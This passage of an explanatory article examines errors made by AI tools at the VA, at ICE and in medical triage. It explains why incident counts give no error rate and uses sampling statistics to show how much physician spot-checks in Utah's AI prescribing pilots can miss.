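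An expert quoted by ProPublica offered the general opinion that AI "gives convincing looking answers that are frequently wrong". The investigation documents missing information and poor instructions, but no case in which the tool's wording or confidence persuaded an official.

The second incident occurred at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) while it was trying to hire 10,000 officers quickly. In January 2026, NBC News, citing two unnamed law enforcement officials, reported that an AI tool had wrongly classified some applicants as having police experience. Experienced recruits qualified for a shorter programme, which The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes as four weeks of online training. Because of the error, many recruits reached field offices without the training they needed.

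Futurism, citing NBC, reports that the tool put most new applicants in the shorter programme. It accepted résumés containing the word "officer", including some from mall security officers and people who said they hoped to become ICE officers. Any human checks failed to keep these recruits out of field offices, and the agency later began calling people back for more training.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that fluency or confidence played a part. They also do not establish that the tool was a language model, since a simple keyword search could make the same mistake. The case is better evidence about acting on unchecked labels than about language models.

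### Why incidents give no error rate

We can't calculate an error rate for the VA or ICE tools because we don't know how many labels were checked or how many of those were wrong. Senate Democrats counted 655 cancelled VA contracts, according to ProPublica, but not all of them were necessarily mislabelled. The number of recruits the ICE tool misplaced is unknown. The VA errors came to light only because reporters obtained the code. Officials had not disclosed AI's role, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.

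Missed dangers are especially hard to count. If a triage model labels a healthy person "urgent", a doctor examines them and discovers the false alarm. But if it labels a heart attack "routine", the patient may go home, go to another hospital or die, all without anyone checking the label.

The number of incident reports can be a poor measure of the number of errors. Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports in ten weeks, while the physicians' grades suggest that around 20,000 visits in the same period contained a treatment error. Most of those errors, though, probably caused no serious harm and would not have called for a report.

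A service that reports more incidents can be safer than one that reports fewer. Suppose one emergency line misses 50 emergencies a year and traces 80% of them, while another of the same size misses 200 and traces 5%. The first records 40 incidents and the second only 10, although the second misses four times as many emergencies.

Checking a random sample of labels avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone noticing an error. Penda's silent alerts also provided evidence after a young adult in the comparison group died. The records showed that the tool had raised red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the officer could not see them.

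### Utah's staged oversight

Utah is applying both full review and sampling to an AI system that prescribes acne treatment. The system belongs to Nolla Health, and the pilot began in October 2026. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes, physician review has three stages:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect.
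2. A physician reviews the system's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. A physician then checks a weekly sample.

Requiring approval before a prescription is issued can prevent errors that later review might catch only after the patient has started taking the medication. Reviewing only a sample of prescriptions leaves most individual errors uncorrected and mainly shows whether the system is getting worse. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, and the company may not disclaim liability for physical harm that its AI causes. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

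An earlier Utah pilot, run by Doctronic, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, and that either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The error rate is therefore 9% if the first physician's objection is enough to count as an error, and 3% if both must object.

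### How many errors a sample can miss

If a share *p* of prescriptions are wrong and a physician checks *n* at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Prescriptions checked, no errors found | Highest compatible error rate | Errors per 10,000 prescriptions |
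|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,589 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 582 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

If a physician finds nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be about 3%. A dangerous mistake that occurs once in 1,000 prescriptions has only a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 and a 39% chance of appearing among the first 500.

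Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions can miss errors. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a week, ten are wrong, and a physician checks 50 at random, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the errors. Doctronic's pilot will eventually check about 10% of renewals, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore. At that rate, any single error has a 90% chance of not being reviewed.

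These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. If the physician catches only 80% of errors, the highest error rate compatible with 500 clean checks rises from 0.60% to 0.75%. The figures also assume that the system and its patient population stay the same, so the count has to restart whenever the model is updated. A sample that includes only prescriptions the system issued will also miss patients whom it wrongly turned away.

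Missed emergencies are similarly hard for a triage service to find. In the invented example of 1,000 calls, Classifier B labels 810 calls harmless, and five of them are emergencies. A nurse who rechecks 50 of the 810 at random has a 27% chance of finding at least one. If the model's confidence separates right labels from wrong ones, the nurse can find more by checking the least confident labels first. But some checks still have to be random, because otherwise the service would never recheck the emergencies that the model confidently labelled harmless.
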